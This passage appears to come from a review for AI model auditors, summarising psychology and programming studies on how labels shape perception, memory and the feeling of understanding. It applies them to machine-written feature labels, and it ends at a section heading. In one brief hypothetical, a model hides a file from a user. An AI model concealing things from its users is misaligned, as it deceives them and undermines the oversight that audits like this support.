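Kaicher repeated the experiment online with 76 adults, 19 in each of four groups, and found no overall advantage for the two label groups over the other two (*p* = 0.30). People who heard the names scored 8.5 percentage points higher than people who read them, but Kaicher analyzed each person's nine blocks of trials as if they came from nine different people. This makes differences between groups look more certain than they are, and it can also hide real differences in how quickly the groups improved, so the failure to replicate isn't conclusive. The participants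 were also older than the original undergraduates, averaging 44, and worked on their own computers.

The evidence for labels was stronger in a version with two types of fish, reported in Werner, Braun and colleagues' *The special role of verbal labels in concept formation*. People who read a made-up name after each answer did better in training than people who got no name. After the researchers removed the names and the feedback, the group that had learned with names showed only a tendency towards an advantage. Labels may speed up learning under some conditions, but the effect is less dependable than the 2007 result suggested.

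#### Labels make groups look tidier

Suffill and colleagues studied how labels affect people's idea of a category once they have seen its members. In their first experiment, they divided 129 students into three groups. Two groups practised matching irregular shapes from two visibly different families. One of these groups heard a nonsense word with each shape, "talp" for one family and "gek" for the other, and the other group heard white noise. The third group had no practice. All the students then arranged 20 shapes on a screen by similarity, in as many clusters as they liked.

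The researchers divided the average distance between shapes from different families by the average distance between shapes from the same family. This ratio was roughly 1.9 for people who had heard the words, and 1.5 for both those who had heard noise and those who had no practice. The words also made people's arrangements more alike, with an average correlation between two people of about 0.20 with words and 0.12 with noise.

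The people who heard words also spent longer on the matching task, which might explain some of the difference. A second experiment, with 122 adults and distorted circles and squares, removed that problem. The arrangements made by people who had heard words were still more alike than those made by people who had heard noise (0.35 against 0.27), but the families of shapes were no longer reliably further apart.

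Forming tidier groups is an advantage when the families are real, as they were here, but it would be a problem if someone had given one name to a mixed set.

#### When labels slow learning

Labels can also make categories harder to learn. In *Linguistic Overhypotheses in Category Learning*, Ivanova and Hofer describe a computer model in which a label changes what the learner expects a category to look like before the learner has seen much evidence. The label speeds up learning if the true category fits that expectation and slows it down otherwise. They built the model to explain the alien experiment and a 2011 study by Brojde, Porter and Colunga.

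Suppose a learner expects things with the same name to share a shape, as chairs and cups do. If the experimenter has sorted the objects by texture, the learner will look at shapes because of the name, and a learner who was given no name might notice the texture sooner. The first learner's mistake is to assume that a named group must be the usual kind of group, since a nonsense name like "leebish" can't itself be false. Feature labels might encourage the same assumption. Readers may expect a named feature to track a topic, when it could track a spelling pattern or a position in the sentence.

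### Sensitivity and readiness to say yes

A word might help someone see a faint object, or it might only make them readier to say they saw it. Lupyan and Spivey acknowledge in *Redundant spoken labels facilitate perception of multiple items* that a label may alter perception or a person's "decision criteria".

Experimenters separate the two by showing the object on some trials and leaving it out on others. They convert the hit rate *H* and the false-alarm rate *F* into standard scores with the function *z*, which is 0 for a rate of 50%, positive above it and negative below it. Two measures follow:

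*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

Sensitivity, *d*′, measures how well someone can tell whether the object is there. It is 0 when they say yes equally often whether or not the object is present. The criterion, *c*, is 0 when someone favors neither answer and negative when they lean towards yes. The numbers below are invented, with the object present on half the trials.

| | Hits | False alarms | *d*′ | *c* | Answers right |
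|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0 | 80% |
| Label improves sensitivity | 88% | 12% | 2.35 | 0 | 88% |
| Label makes people readier to say yes | 88% | 31% | 1.67 | −0.34 | 78.5% |

Someone who counted only hits would credit both labels with the same benefit.

#### Experiments that found better sensitivity

In *Making the Invisible Visible*, Lupyan and Spivey (2010) flashed letters on a screen and asked people whether a letter had appeared. Hearing the letter's name beforehand improved detection sensitivity (*d*′), but seeing a preview of the letter did not, which is surprising because a preview shows exactly what to look for. The name helped only when it matched the letter, and it helped people with more vivid mental imagery more.

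Other researchers hide a picture by showing it to one eye and a flickering pattern to the other, so that at first the viewer sees only the pattern. Paffen, Sahakian and colleagues (2021), in *Unpredictive linguistic verbal cues accelerate congruent visual targets into awareness*, found that viewers became aware of the hidden picture sooner when it matched a word they had been given, even though the words did not predict which picture was coming and people had no reason to use them as a clue.

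*The label-feedback effect is influenced by target category in visual search* (Frugarello, Rusconi and Job, 2024) reports another detection study, with a task more like an ordinary search. The analysis covered 186 people, who looked for a garment or a weapon among twelve objects. Before each search, they either read the category's name and heard it spoken, read it and heard white noise, only read it, or only heard it. People who read the name answered 39 milliseconds faster when they also heard it than when they heard the noise, as the researchers had predicted in their main hypothesis, registered before they collected data. In an exploratory analysis, *d*′ was also higher when people heard the name, at 2.50 against 2.34 with the noise.

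People who only read the word had a *d*′ of 2.10. Adding meaningless white noise raised sensitivity by 0.24, more than the further 0.16 gained by replacing the noise with the spoken name. Perhaps any sound made people more alert. Every condition included a written or spoken label, so the study didn't compare having a label with having none.

The spoken name also failed to help with one of the three categories, "improper weapons", an Italian legal term for objects such as hammers, scissors and baseball bats that have another purpose but can be used to hurt someone. Frugarello and colleagues suggest that the name can't activate typical traits because the members have few in common. Many labels that interest auditors may be like this. Passages about "strategic manipulation" might include a chess game, a business negotiation and a lie to a friend, which don't resemble one another the way shirts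 do.

#### Seeing a rower in scattered dots

*Linguistic labels cue biological motion perception and misperception* (Slivac, Hervais-Adelman and colleagues, 2021) provides the clearest evidence that labels can cause perceptual errors. The researchers showed Dutch speakers 13 moving dots that marked a person's joints, hidden among hundreds of other moving dots. When the 13 dots are in the right places, viewers see a figure rowing, walking, dancing or chopping wood. On half the trials, the researchers scrambled the dots' starting positions but kept each dot's movement, so there was no figure to see. Participants had to say whether they saw coherent biological motion.

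In the first experiment, with 40 people, some trials followed a word that matched the action, such as "rower". Compared with a row of symbols, the matching word raised the odds of a hit by about 26% and the odds of a false alarm by about 55%. At those odds, an 85% hit rate would rise to 88%, and a 10% false-alarm rate would rise to 15%. The criterion moved towards yes, and *d*′ did not change. Words such as "brother", which suggest a body but no particular movement, had weaker effects.

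The word that caused the false alarms partly matched what people saw. After "rower", the scrambled dots still moved the way a rower's joints move, and only their arrangement was wrong. A second experiment with another 40 people included words for the wrong action, such as "dancer" before a walking figure, and these did not increase false alarms. The odds of a false alarm were about 30% higher after a word that matched the movement than after one that didn't. People seem to have been misled when some of the evidence fitted the word.

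The effect was less stable than the first experiment alone would suggest. In the second, matching words did not clearly produce more false alarms than no word. In a third, people had to tell upright figures from upside-down ones, and the words changed neither *d*′ nor the criterion. Matching words still produced more false alarms than mismatched ones, but only just.

Slivac and colleagues argue that the words changed what people saw as well as what they were willing to report. They note that participants had little time to plan a strategy and didn't press "yes" more often overall. These arguments are reasonable, but a change in criterion alone isn't enough to tell whether someone saw a rower or guessed that there was one. For an audit, this distinction matters less than the extra false alarms, which would do the same harm either way.

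### Memory for labelled objects

If labels make the details of a particular object less prominent, people should remember labelled objects less exactly. Lupyan tested this in 2008 with pictures of furniture and lamps. Participants saw each picture for 300 milliseconds and either named its category or said whether they liked it. They were later worse at recognising the pictures they had named. Lupyan concluded that naming a chair had shifted the memory of it towards a typical chair. *Representational shifts made visible* (Kelly and Heit, 2014) summarises the experiment and the argument that followed.

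Two other teams disagreed. They found that judging which way a chair was facing, or where it was on the screen, led to memories as poor as naming it did. They argued that naming did no damage, and that deciding whether you like a chair makes you look at it more carefully.

Kelly and Heit tested the direction of the shift in four experiments. People saw a red or green patch, named its colour or said whether they liked it, and then judged whether a second patch was the same. The second patch was either the same shade or a more or less typical red or green. In all four experiments, people confused the original more with less typical shades than with more typical ones, the opposite of what would be expected if memory had drifted towards the typical colour. In the first experiment, *d*′, which measures how well people told the original from the other shades, was 0.61 for more typical shades and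 0.32 for less typical ones.

The shift was about as large when people had not named the colour. Naming made a difference in only one experiment, where it improved memory, with a *d*′ of 0.50 for named colours and 0.25 for colours people had only rated. The researchers had to exclude about a third of their 205 participants, but including them did not change the pattern.

Kelly and Heit think the improvement may have occurred because naming the colour directed people's attention to the property being tested. By contrast, the label "chair" doesn't help people remember which chair they saw. A feature label could have either effect. "Phrases related to secrecy" directs an auditor to the topic of the examples, which helps if the question is about the topic, but it gives the auditor no reason to remember the details of any one passage.

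### The dispute over mechanism

Xue, Wilson and Peterson (2025), in *Semantic influences on object detection*, accept that words help people detect objects but reject the label-feedback explanation. They reanalysed experiments with 321 students. Each student briefly saw a rectangle divided by a wavy border into a black side and a white side, and reported which side seemed to contain a figure. The border traced part of a familiar object, such as a bell or a woman, on one side and a meaningless shape on the other. In some experiments, students first read a word that named either the object or something unrelated, equally often.

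The researchers fitted a drift diffusion model, which treats a decision as noisy evidence building up over time. In each short interval d*t*, the running total *y* changes by

d*y* = *v*·d*t* + noise

A person decides "right" or "left" when the accumulated evidence *y* reaches one of two limits. The drift rate *v* is the average speed at which evidence builds up. The threshold is how much evidence the person needs, and the starting point reflects any leaning towards one answer before the picture appears. A fourth quantity is the time spent on everything else, such as pressing the button. Each quantity affects speed and accuracy differently, so researchers can estimate all four from the pattern of response times and correct and incorrect answers.

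Correct words increased the drift rate. Without words, it was 0.98 for upright objects and 0.80 for upside-down ones. In the first study with words, correct words added 0.83 for upright objects and 0.45 for upside-down ones. Xue and colleagues regard the smaller increase for upside-down objects as evidence against label feedback. An upside-down bell has the same edges and curves as an upright one, so a word that activated these simple features should help equally with both. They propose that the word activates a network of knowledge about bells, including what a whole bell usually looks like.

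The researchers based their second argument on the effects of wrong words. Words for something very different from the object had no measurable effect on the drift rate or the threshold, although they should interfere most if words prepare the eye for particular features. When the wrong words came from the same broad class as the object, such as "book" before a bell (both artificial), people needed more evidence before deciding than people who saw no words. But the thresholds in the two studies with words did not differ reliably from each other (*p* = 0.14), which weakens this part of the argument.

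The task also can't show a readiness to say yes, because participants answered "left" or "right". Every trial contained a figure. A correct word always fitted the side that the researchers counted as correct, and no word fitted the other side. The faster build-up of evidence may therefore show only that people are good at finding what a word names, not that words help them judge whether it is there.

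Lupyan himself co-authored a study that found no sign of label feedback. In Kranjec, Lupyan and Chatterjee's *Categorical Biases in Perceiving Spatial Relations* (2014), people compared the positions of dots around a cross. When the regions had simple names, such as "above" or "left", people were 3 percentage points better at noticing that two dots lay in different regions, and 8 points worse at noticing different positions within one region. Label feedback predicts both effects, because names should exaggerate the differences between categories and blur the differences within them.

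The researchers then tried to weaken the effect by making people hold a colour word in memory, and to strengthen it by training them to link the positions with the words. Neither changed the pattern. The words may follow divisions that people already see, or a lifetime of using the words may have made the divisions permanent. The three experiments had only 10, 17 and 14 participants, so they could have missed a modest effect. They still show that a match between words and perception doesn't prove that the words are affecting perception at that moment.

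Slivac and colleagues mention a more modest explanation from Klemfuss and colleagues (2012), that a word helps by reducing what people must hold in memory while they search. This could also explain why experienced users find feature labels so convenient, even if the labels don't change how anyone sees the examples.

### Reading activating examples under a label

The direct effects on vision probably matter little to an auditor. Frugarello and colleagues note that the benefit of a spoken name tends to last a few hundred milliseconds. The pictures in these experiments were often on screen for less than a second, whereas an auditor can read and reread a passage for as long as necessary. Many of the benefits also came from spoken words, but auditors read labels silently, and the results for written words are mixed. Written words sped up the build-up of evidence in Xue and colleagues' task, gave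 Kaicher's learners no measurable benefit over the location cue, and made Slivac and colleagues' participants more inclined to say yes without making them more sensitive.

The effects on categorization are more likely to carry over to auditing, because they don't depend on a brief glimpse. In Suffill and colleagues' experiment, the words affected how participants sorted the shapes even after the words had stopped. If feature labels work similarly, two auditors who read the same label over the same examples will tend to agree about what the feature means, even if the label is wrong. Their agreement would then be weaker evidence than it looks, and a team that wanted an independent second opinion would have to show the second auditor the examples without the label.

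Half-right labels, such as "hidden information" on a feature that responds to journalism about secrets, are also likely to cause trouble. They resemble the scrambled rower, which matched the word only in its parts. This is only an analogy, because nobody has run Slivac and colleagues' test with passages of text.

If labels made auditors more willing to call a model flawed, the damage would depend on how many models are flawed. In the experiments, a target was usually present on half the trials. Suppose instead that only 50 of 1,000 models are flawed, and that a label moves auditors from the first row of the table above to the last. They would catch 44 flawed models instead of 40, but wrongly accuse about 295 clean ones instead of 190.

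Most of the words in these experiments were correct or, like "talp", had no meaning that could be wrong. Auditors don't know how accurate their labels are, and they might learn to distrust them after seeing a few bad ones. None of the experiments measured whether people did this or how sure they were of each answer, so the results can't show whether the person who saw a rower in scattered dots was certain or guessing. A feature label may also affect confidence in a way that a name like "leebish" doesn't, because the label seems to explain what the feature does.

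## Psychology experiments on labels and the feeling of understanding

In Molière's play *Le Malade imaginaire* (1673), a doctor examining a medical candidate asks why opium puts people to sleep. The candidate answers that opium contains a "dormitive virtue", whose nature is to dull the senses, and the chorus applauds. "Dormitive" means sleep-inducing, so the candidate is only saying that opium causes sleep because it has the power to cause sleep.

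An auditor could make the same mistake. Suppose a model hides a file from a user while a feature labelled "concealment" is active. Saying that the model hid the file because its concealment feature was active sounds like an explanation, but the label may add little to what the auditor already saw, because it came from passages about concealment. An auditor who feels they understand the episode may stop investigating and become too sure of their verdict. Psychologists have studied how names create a feeling of understanding, but have done much less work on whether that feeling makes people overconfident.

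### Giving a tendency a name

Giffin, Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo (2017), in *The explanatory effect of a label*, tested whether a name makes a circular explanation more persuasive. In their first experiment, 160 adults in the United States each read a short story about someone behaving strangely. In one story, Randy takes an expensive painting from his office after a co-worker jokes that he should. Half the participants read that Randy did it because he has a tendency to imitate others and obey commands. The other half read the same text, except that it called this tendency "Depathapy", a word the researchers had made up.

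People found the explanation more satisfying when it included the name, giving it an average rating of 4.40 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 3.40 without the name. With the name, they also thought it more likely that another person with the tendency would behave like Randy (5.31 against 4.29) and that the tendency was biological (4.08 against 3.50), and they blamed Randy less.

In a second experiment, both versions called the tendency a "condition", and people still found the explanation more satisfying with the name (4.39 against 3.58). In a third, both versions said that the condition *caused* the tendency, and the name no longer made a significant difference. Giffin and colleagues conclude that a name leads people to assume an underlying cause, so it adds nothing once the text supplies one. The third experiment is the weakest evidence of the three because its printed averages don't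 match the reported statistical tests. But in the first two, belief in a common cause statistically accounted for part of the name's effect.

Everyone in these experiments read a full description of the tendency, so the results show the effect of adding a name to a description. A feature label is usually a description itself. The closest equivalent in an audit would be rewording "this feature is active on passages about secrets" as "the secrecy feature", which makes a pattern in some text sound like a component of the model. That rewording might have a similar effect, but these experiments didn't test it.

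#### A replication and a one-week delay

Aslanov, Sudorgina and Kotov (2022), in a paper also called *The Explanatory Effect of a Label*, repeated the first experiment in Russian with 314 people, mostly students. The name again made the explanation more satisfying, but it accounted for only 3.3% of the variation in ratings, compared with 7.3% in the original. The name did not make people more likely to believe in a common cause (*p* = 0.64). This is a problem for Giffin and colleagues' account, in which that belief produces the effect.

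In a second experiment, 133 students read a story and returned a week later to write down what they remembered. Of the 68 who had seen the word "depathapy", only 5 mentioned it, but 72% called the behaviour an illness or gave it the name of a real disorder, such as "kleptomania", compared with 25% of the students who had read the story without the word. Those who had seen the word remembered more of the story's facts (37% against 27%).

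The students then rated the explanation, and the name's effect on satisfaction was no longer statistically significant on its own. The name may still have had an effect, since the experiment was small and the effect was not significantly weaker than in the first experiment. The ratings also can't show whether a forgotten name still influences people, because the questionnaire apparently repeated the name to students who had originally read it. This doesn't affect the written recollections, which the students completed before the ratings. If auditors' memories work similarly, an auditor who read the label "phrases related to secrecy or hidden information" might later forget the wording and remember only that the model was hiding something.

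### Labels in common use

Hemmatian and Sloman ran four experiments on label entrenchment, the degree to which a community accepts and uses a label. "Insomnia", for example, is more entrenched than a word two doctors have just coined. According to *Explaining without Information*, a summary of the experiments, participants in the first two rated explanations with unentrenched labels as less comprehensive and less natural, even when the label was just another name for the thing it was supposed to explain. The effect also appeared in the third and fourth experiments, which used new labels that groups of experts had coined and ruled out familiarity as the cause. Most participants in those two experiments could not report that entrenchment had affected their judgements, so asking auditors whether a label influenced them may not reveal much.

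*What Gives a Diagnostic Label Value?* (Hemmatian, Chan and Sloman, 2020) extended the work to medical diagnoses. In one scenario, a psychiatrist sees a patient with unfounded worries about parasites and asks two colleagues why he has these symptoms. One replies, "Because he has perreptophobia." Some participants read that mental health experts already used this name. Others read that the two colleagues had found no record of the symptoms and had invented the name. Both groups read that nothing else was known about perreptophobia. Participants still thought the reply answered the question better when experts already used the name.

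A second experiment used "favoniphobia", an unusual fear of winds. Some participants read that its symptoms occurred together by chance, with no common cause. Widespread use of the label still raised the ratings, and it strengthened participants' belief in a common cause even though they had acknowledged that there wasn't one.

People might have rated a label highly only because it was convenient in conversation, so another experiment asked separately how likely they were to use the label and how well it explained the symptoms. Both ratings were higher when the label was commonly used, even though the scenario stated that it had no descriptive, causal or predictive value. Feature labels are also convenient, so their users could make a similar mistake.

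Hemmatian and colleagues also tested mental health professionals, who generally thought that uninformative labels were bad explanations. They still preferred labels in common use to newly invented ones, though the evidence was weaker than for laypeople (*p* = 0.039). Their preference disappeared when the experiment drew attention to this difference, but laypeople's did not. Experts may be able to correct for the effect if they notice it.

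The effect also occurs in politics. *Label Entrenchment Heuristic in Political Communities* (Molnar and Sloman, 2025) found that Americans rated a circular explanation as more informative if either party's supporters commonly used its label, and as more persuasive if those supporters belonged to their own party. By analogy, AI safety researchers might be more impressed by the label "deception" than the examples behind it justify, because people in their field use the word constantly.

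### What a name seems to promise

Researchers disagree about why names have these effects. Giffin and colleagues think that people take a name as a sign of a hidden cause, while Hemmatian and Sloman think that people take it as a sign that someone in their community understands the phenomenon.

The hidden-cause account fits a broader claim by Ahn, Taylor and colleagues, who argue in *Causal essentialism in kinds* that people believe members of a real kind share an underlying essence that causes their visible features, and that this belief is weaker for arbitrary groups. Wilkenfeld, Asselin and Lombrozo tested a similar idea with 141 people in *Are Symptom Clusters Explanatory?* Participants read about a persistently sad alien whose doctor diagnoses him with Gordon's Disease. Some read that doctors diagnose the disease by finding a particular cause, others that doctors use a list of symptoms,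 and others that doctors draw the disease's name out of a hat. Participants then rated statements about, for example, whether they understood why the alien was sad.

The diagnosis seemed most explanatory when it was based on a cause and least explanatory when it was drawn from a hat. People in the symptom-list group read that the disease did not always have the same cause, but many still thought a common cause was likely. Across all three groups, belief in a common cause accounted for about 35% of the variation in ratings. In a further experiment, the diagnosis did not seem more explanatory when doctors had a good practical reason for grouping the symptoms than when the grouping was a historical accident. The researchers excluded 67 people from the first experiment and 59 from the second, mostly for failing comprehension and attention checks, so less careful readers might respond differently.

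The community account better explains why common use matters when the stated causes are the same. The two accounts can also be combined, since the favoniphobia result suggests that people take common use as a sign that a cause exists, presumably because they assume somebody has found it. But Giffin and colleagues found no significant evidence that the name "Depathapy" made people think experts recognised the disorder, so a name can be satisfying even when people don't assume somebody has found a cause.

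Aslanov and colleagues propose a third account, in which people learn from a name what sort of thing they are dealing with, in this case an illness, and then apply what they already know about illnesses. This account fits the students' recollections well, and it may also be the most relevant one for feature labels, which use familiar words. An auditor who sees the label "deception" could apply what they know about human liars and assume motives and plans that the model may not have.

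#### Filling gaps in weak explanations

Cruz and Lombrozo (2025), in *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, ran nine experiments with 6,698 people to study why technical words can make an explanation more satisfying even when readers don't understand them. Some of the explanations were circular. For example, one explanation of why some candy sparks when crushed was only that crushing candy can produce visible light. Adding jargon to circular explanations, such as a phrase about colliding "charged leptons", made them more satisfying by 0.68 points on a 7-point scale. Even made-up terms such as "dryholysis" increased satisfaction. Adding jargon to a complete explanation did not make it more satisfying.

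Participants noticed gaps in the circular explanations, but they noticed fewer when the explanations included jargon. Noticing fewer gaps accounted for part of jargon's effect on satisfaction in one experiment and all of it in two others. Jargon also made the writer seem more expert, but it did this even for complete explanations, which it did not make more satisfying. Perceived expertise therefore can't fully explain jargon's effect on satisfaction.

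If labels work the same way, they will influence auditors most when evidence is scarce. An auditor with only a list of active features has many gaps in their explanation, and the labels may seem to fill them. An auditor who has traced how a feature changes a model's behaviour doesn't need its name to make the explanation feel complete.

Most feature labels contain no jargon, but plain wording may not prevent overconfidence. *Deconstructing the Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2015) reports that any reference to the brain affected people's judgements as much as neuroscience jargon did. When 255 people chose between a good and a bad explanation, they usually chose the good one, except when only the bad one mentioned neuroscience. A reference to a model's internals could have a similar appeal.

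However, this wider effect is not dependable. In three preregistered studies, Lonergan, Nagel and colleagues (2023), in *The Effects of Reductive Explanations, Scientific Topic, and Political Attitudes*, could not reproduce a general preference for explanations with such jargon. The quality of the explanations may account for part of the disagreement, since Cruz and Lombrozo found a benefit only for poor ones.

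### When a language model writes the label

Relying on a name is often reasonable. Keil (2010), in *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, argues that science succeeds despite gaps in each scientist's understanding because scientists learn to draw on what others understand. A patient who hears the word "diabetes" may not know how the disease works but can correctly assume that doctors do. Cruz and Lombrozo point out that people who find jargon satisfying aren't necessarily irrational, because the jargon may stand for knowledge other people have.

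How much a name should increase someone's belief that the thing is understood depends on how selectively people give names. Bayes' rule expresses this in terms of odds:

odds after seeing the name = odds before × P(name | somebody understands it) / P(name | nobody does)

Suppose doctors have an accepted name for 60% of the conditions they understand and 20% of those they don't. A name is then three times as likely for a condition they understand, so learning that a condition has one should move someone from even odds that doctors understand it to odds of 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. A labelling program can write a phrase for nearly every feature it receives, whether or not anybody understands the feature, so the existence of a label is almost no evidence that anybody does.

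The label's wording is still evidence, because the labelling model based it on real examples. An auditor can reasonably expect a feature labelled "requests for secrecy" to have something to do with secrecy. But they can't assume that the label is backed by a body of research, as "diabetes" is, because it may be based on a few dozen short passages that no person has read.

Inferring a hidden cause is more reasonable for features than for Randy's depathapy. Researchers can measure a feature inside the model, whereas the word "depathapy" gives no evidence of anything inside Randy. But the feature would be just as real if it were identified only by a number, so its name shouldn't increase anyone's belief that it causes the behaviour. Testing whether it does requires an experiment that changes the feature, like the one Puri and colleagues ran.

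The labelling model's reliability also matters. Tešić and Hahn, in *The impact of explanations as communicative acts on belief in a claim*, treat an explanation as a message from a person or a machine and examine how the source's reliability affects what people believe. An automatic label usually sounds equally definite whether or not the evidence for it is good, while a colleague can admit to being unsure what a feature does. Auditors who rely on automatic labels therefore need to know how often the labeller is wrong.

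### The illusion of explanatory depth

People also overestimate their understanding of familiar things. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure:

1. Participants learned to rate understanding on a 7-point scale, using examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
2. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a zipper and a can opener.
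3. They wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of how four of the items worked.
4. They answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation.
5. They rated their understanding again.

In several experiments, Rozenblit and Keil found that people rated their understanding of how something works lower after trying to explain it. People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta, so a general tendency to boast doesn't fully explain the result. Other researchers have since found the same overestimation in children and in adult experts.

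People may be particularly bad at judging their understanding of mechanisms because they confuse it with knowing what a device does. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone trying to pair a phone with a wireless speaker, who asks how it works but wants instructions rather than an explanation of radio waves. People who can use a device may therefore think they understand its mechanism, and they rate their understanding lower when asked explicitly about the mechanism. Feature labels invite the same confusion because they describe what a feature responds to, but not how the model computes the feature or uses it later.

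#### Why explaining lowers the ratings

The usual explanation is that people discover gaps in their knowledge when they try to describe each step. Someone may think they understand zippers until they have to say what the slider does to the teeth. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* reports three preregistered studies in which explaining one thing also lowered people's ratings of how well they understood unrelated things. For example, people reported knowing less about how snow forms after trying to explain how a zipper works. Thinking about zippers is unlikely to have revealed gaps in their knowledge of snow, so explaining may also make people more modest about their knowledge in general.

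General modesty might make auditors less overconfident on average, but it would not help them tell which of their verdicts were wrong.

Cruz and Lombrozo found a more selective effect when they had 512 people read two circular explanations, one with jargon and one without, and then try to explain both phenomena themselves. Satisfaction with the jargon version fell by 0.42 points, while satisfaction with the plain version rose by 0.13. People's ratings of how well they could explain the phenomena changed in the same way. If explaining had only made people more modest, both sets of ratings would have fallen. The two studies measured different things, so explaining may both make people more modest and expose particular gaps.

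*The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) argues that the illusion could affect scientists as well as laypeople. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may believe they know things they can easily get from a search engine or an AI. A website with a label for every feature could have the same effect on auditors, though neither work tested this.

### Felt understanding and confidence in a verdict

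Most of these experiments asked people how satisfying an explanation was or how well they understood something. These ratings can't be right or wrong the way a verdict on a model can, so researchers can't subtract accuracy from them to measure overconfidence. Someone might find "because he has Depathapy" very satisfying and still be unwilling to bet on what Randy will do next. In Cruz and Lombrozo's first three experiments, jargon made people more inclined to consult an expert before deciding whether an explanation was true, and an auditor who reacted that way would be more careful.

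A few studies compared people's beliefs about their knowledge with a measure of their performance. In an international survey, *Explaining public understanding of the concepts of climate change, nutrition, poverty*, over 70% of people said they could explain climate change, but only 41% could identify the scientifically accepted account of it from three options. For healthy nutrition, the figures were over 70% and at least 63%. These gaps suggest people overestimate their understanding, but explaining a topic is a different task from choosing the right account of it. The comparison also doesn't show what effect a label would have.

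Cruz and Lombrozo's last experiment came closest to measuring calibration. Participants in the previous experiment had predicted how good other people would think their explanations were, and 421 new participants rated those explanations. The earlier participants had underestimated the quality of their own explanations, whether or not they had read jargon. The researchers had expected jargon to make them overestimate it.

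Jargon seemed to make people worse at judging *which* of their explanations were good. When people had read jargon but left it out of their own explanations, the ratings they predicted before writing had a correlation of only 0.06 with the ratings they later received. The correlation was 0.16 for predictions made after writing. For topics that people had read about without jargon, the correlations were 0.15 before writing and 0.30 after. This analysis was exploratory, and the ratings came from laypeople, whom jargon also influences, so they are a poor substitute for a known right answer.

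Cruz and Lombrozo also suggest that jargon may lead people to stop looking for information too soon, though they did not measure this. Stopping early could be the most harmful effect of a satisfying label on auditors, because an auditor who stops at the label won't read the activating examples that might show the label is wrong.

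## Experiments with programmers reading named and unnamed code

Programmers who analyse software without its source code have much the same problem as auditors. A compiler turns readable code into machine instructions and usually discards the original variable names. A decompiler, such as Hex-Rays or Ghidra, rebuilds readable code from the instructions. It can't recover the lost names, so it fills in placeholders such as "a1" and "v5". Machine-learning tools then guess meaningful names from the surrounding code, much as a labelling model guesses a label for a numbered feature from its activating examples.

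Researchers can give some programmers code with guessed names and others the same code with placeholders, ask both groups the same questions, and check their answers against what the code does. But few of the programming studies asked people how confident they were, so they are better evidence about accuracy than about overconfidence.

### Guessed names in decompiled code

Yang, Grandel and colleagues (2025), in *A Human Study of Automatically Generated Decompiler Annotations*, tested DIRTY, a tool that guesses variables' names and types (the kind of data each variable holds). The 40 participants were 30 students, 9 professionals and 1 unemployed person, all with some background in reverse engineering (working out what a program does from its compiled form). Each read four functions of at most 50 lines from widely used open-source software. For each function, the researchers randomly assigned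 participants to see either plain Hex-Rays output or the same output with DIRTY's guesses. Participants then answered two questions with definite answers, such as what values the function could return.

The guesses made no significant difference to how often people answered correctly. The estimated effect was slightly negative, but judging by its standard error, the guesses could have lowered the odds of a right answer by about 40% or raised them by about 45%. Someone who would get 65% of the questions right with placeholders might therefore get anywhere from 52% to 73% right with the guesses. People took 26 seconds longer per question with the guesses, but this difference wasn't significant either.

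Participants still rated the guessed names about one point better than the placeholders on a five-point scale of how much a name affected their understanding.

#### Two swapped names

The guesses were most clearly harmful for a function that goes through a tree-shaped data structure and calls a second function on each item. Participants had to match its three arguments (inputs) to their roles.

| True role | Plain decompiler output | With DIRTY's guesses |
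|---|---|---|
| The tree | "a1", a pointer | "t", a tree |
| The function to call | "a2", a function | "e", an unspecified pointer |
| Extra information | "a3", a number | "cmp", a comparison function |

DIRTY correctly guessed that one of the arguments was a function, but it labeled the wrong argument as the function. Almost everyone who saw the plain output answered correctly, but nearly half of those who saw DIRTY's guesses answered wrongly (*p* = 0.01). A single line of the code shows the mistake, because it calls "e" and passes "cmp" to it. People who answered wrongly relied on the names and types, and one wrote, "The main giveaway is the naming." Those who answered correctly generally said they had looked at how the code used each argument.

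Besides introducing the misleading name, DIRTY overwrote a correct type that the plain output had given for "a2". A feature label leaves the activating examples intact, so a bad label may mislead an auditor less if the auditor reads them.

#### Opinions and accuracy

Across all the questions, people who answered wrongly tended to rate DIRTY's types as more helpful than people who answered correctly (*p* = 0.02). Yang and colleagues conclude that users who trust such guesses make more errors. The correlation was weak (about 0.10), and they found no significant link for names. People also gave their ratings after answering, so those who had found a question easy, rightly or wrongly, may have credited the types. The study didn't measure how sure people were of their answers, so it can't show whether the people misled by "cmp" were overconfident.

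On another function, people were right more often and faster on average with DIRTY's guesses, but many complained that the types had hindered them. An auditor may likewise misjudge whether a label helped.

Developers of naming tools usually judge them by how closely the guessed names match the originals. Yang and colleagues found that closer matches weren't reliably associated with better answers, and on most measures they were associated with slower ones. This comparison covers only four functions, which also differed in difficulty, so it is weak evidence that close matches do harm. But it suggests that a label with a high accuracy score may not help the person who reads it.

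### Novices and experts working with a language model

In *Decompiling the Synergy*, Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026) set longer tasks. They asked 24 novices and 24 experts to analyse two programs of about 450 lines each and explain in writing how someone could access a protected file. On one of the two programs, chosen at random, participants could ask a language model to summarise functions, suggest names, look for security flaws or answer questions. Two researchers scored each explanation from 0 to 8. The main measure was the score divided by the minutes spent.

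With the model, novices' average rate rose from 0.04 to 0.07 points per minute (*p* = 0.03), which did not differ significantly from the experts' rate. The experts' own improvement was small and not significant. The novices' result is more encouraging than Yang and colleagues' finding, but the novices had summaries and a chatbot as well as names. The measure also combines understanding with speed.

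The names the model inserted probably don't explain the gain. Participants who added more names, types and comments by hand understood the programs better, but the number the model added had no significant relation to understanding. Basque and colleagues suggest that choosing a name forces people to commit to a hypothesis about what the code does, and that a ready-made name lets them skip this step. Understanding could also be the cause, since people who understand a program can name more of its parts. If Basque and colleagues are right, auditors might learn more by writing their own label for a feature before looking at the machine-generated one.

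The model named standard algorithms correctly 85% of the time, compared with 66% for people. The paper reports this difference as significant but gives a *p*-value of 0.4. For all other functions, the model was right 57% of the time and people 65%, a difference that was not significant. The model may have done better on standard algorithms because their designs are public. Models that label features might likewise do better on familiar topics than on unusual ones.

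#### Security flaws that did not exist

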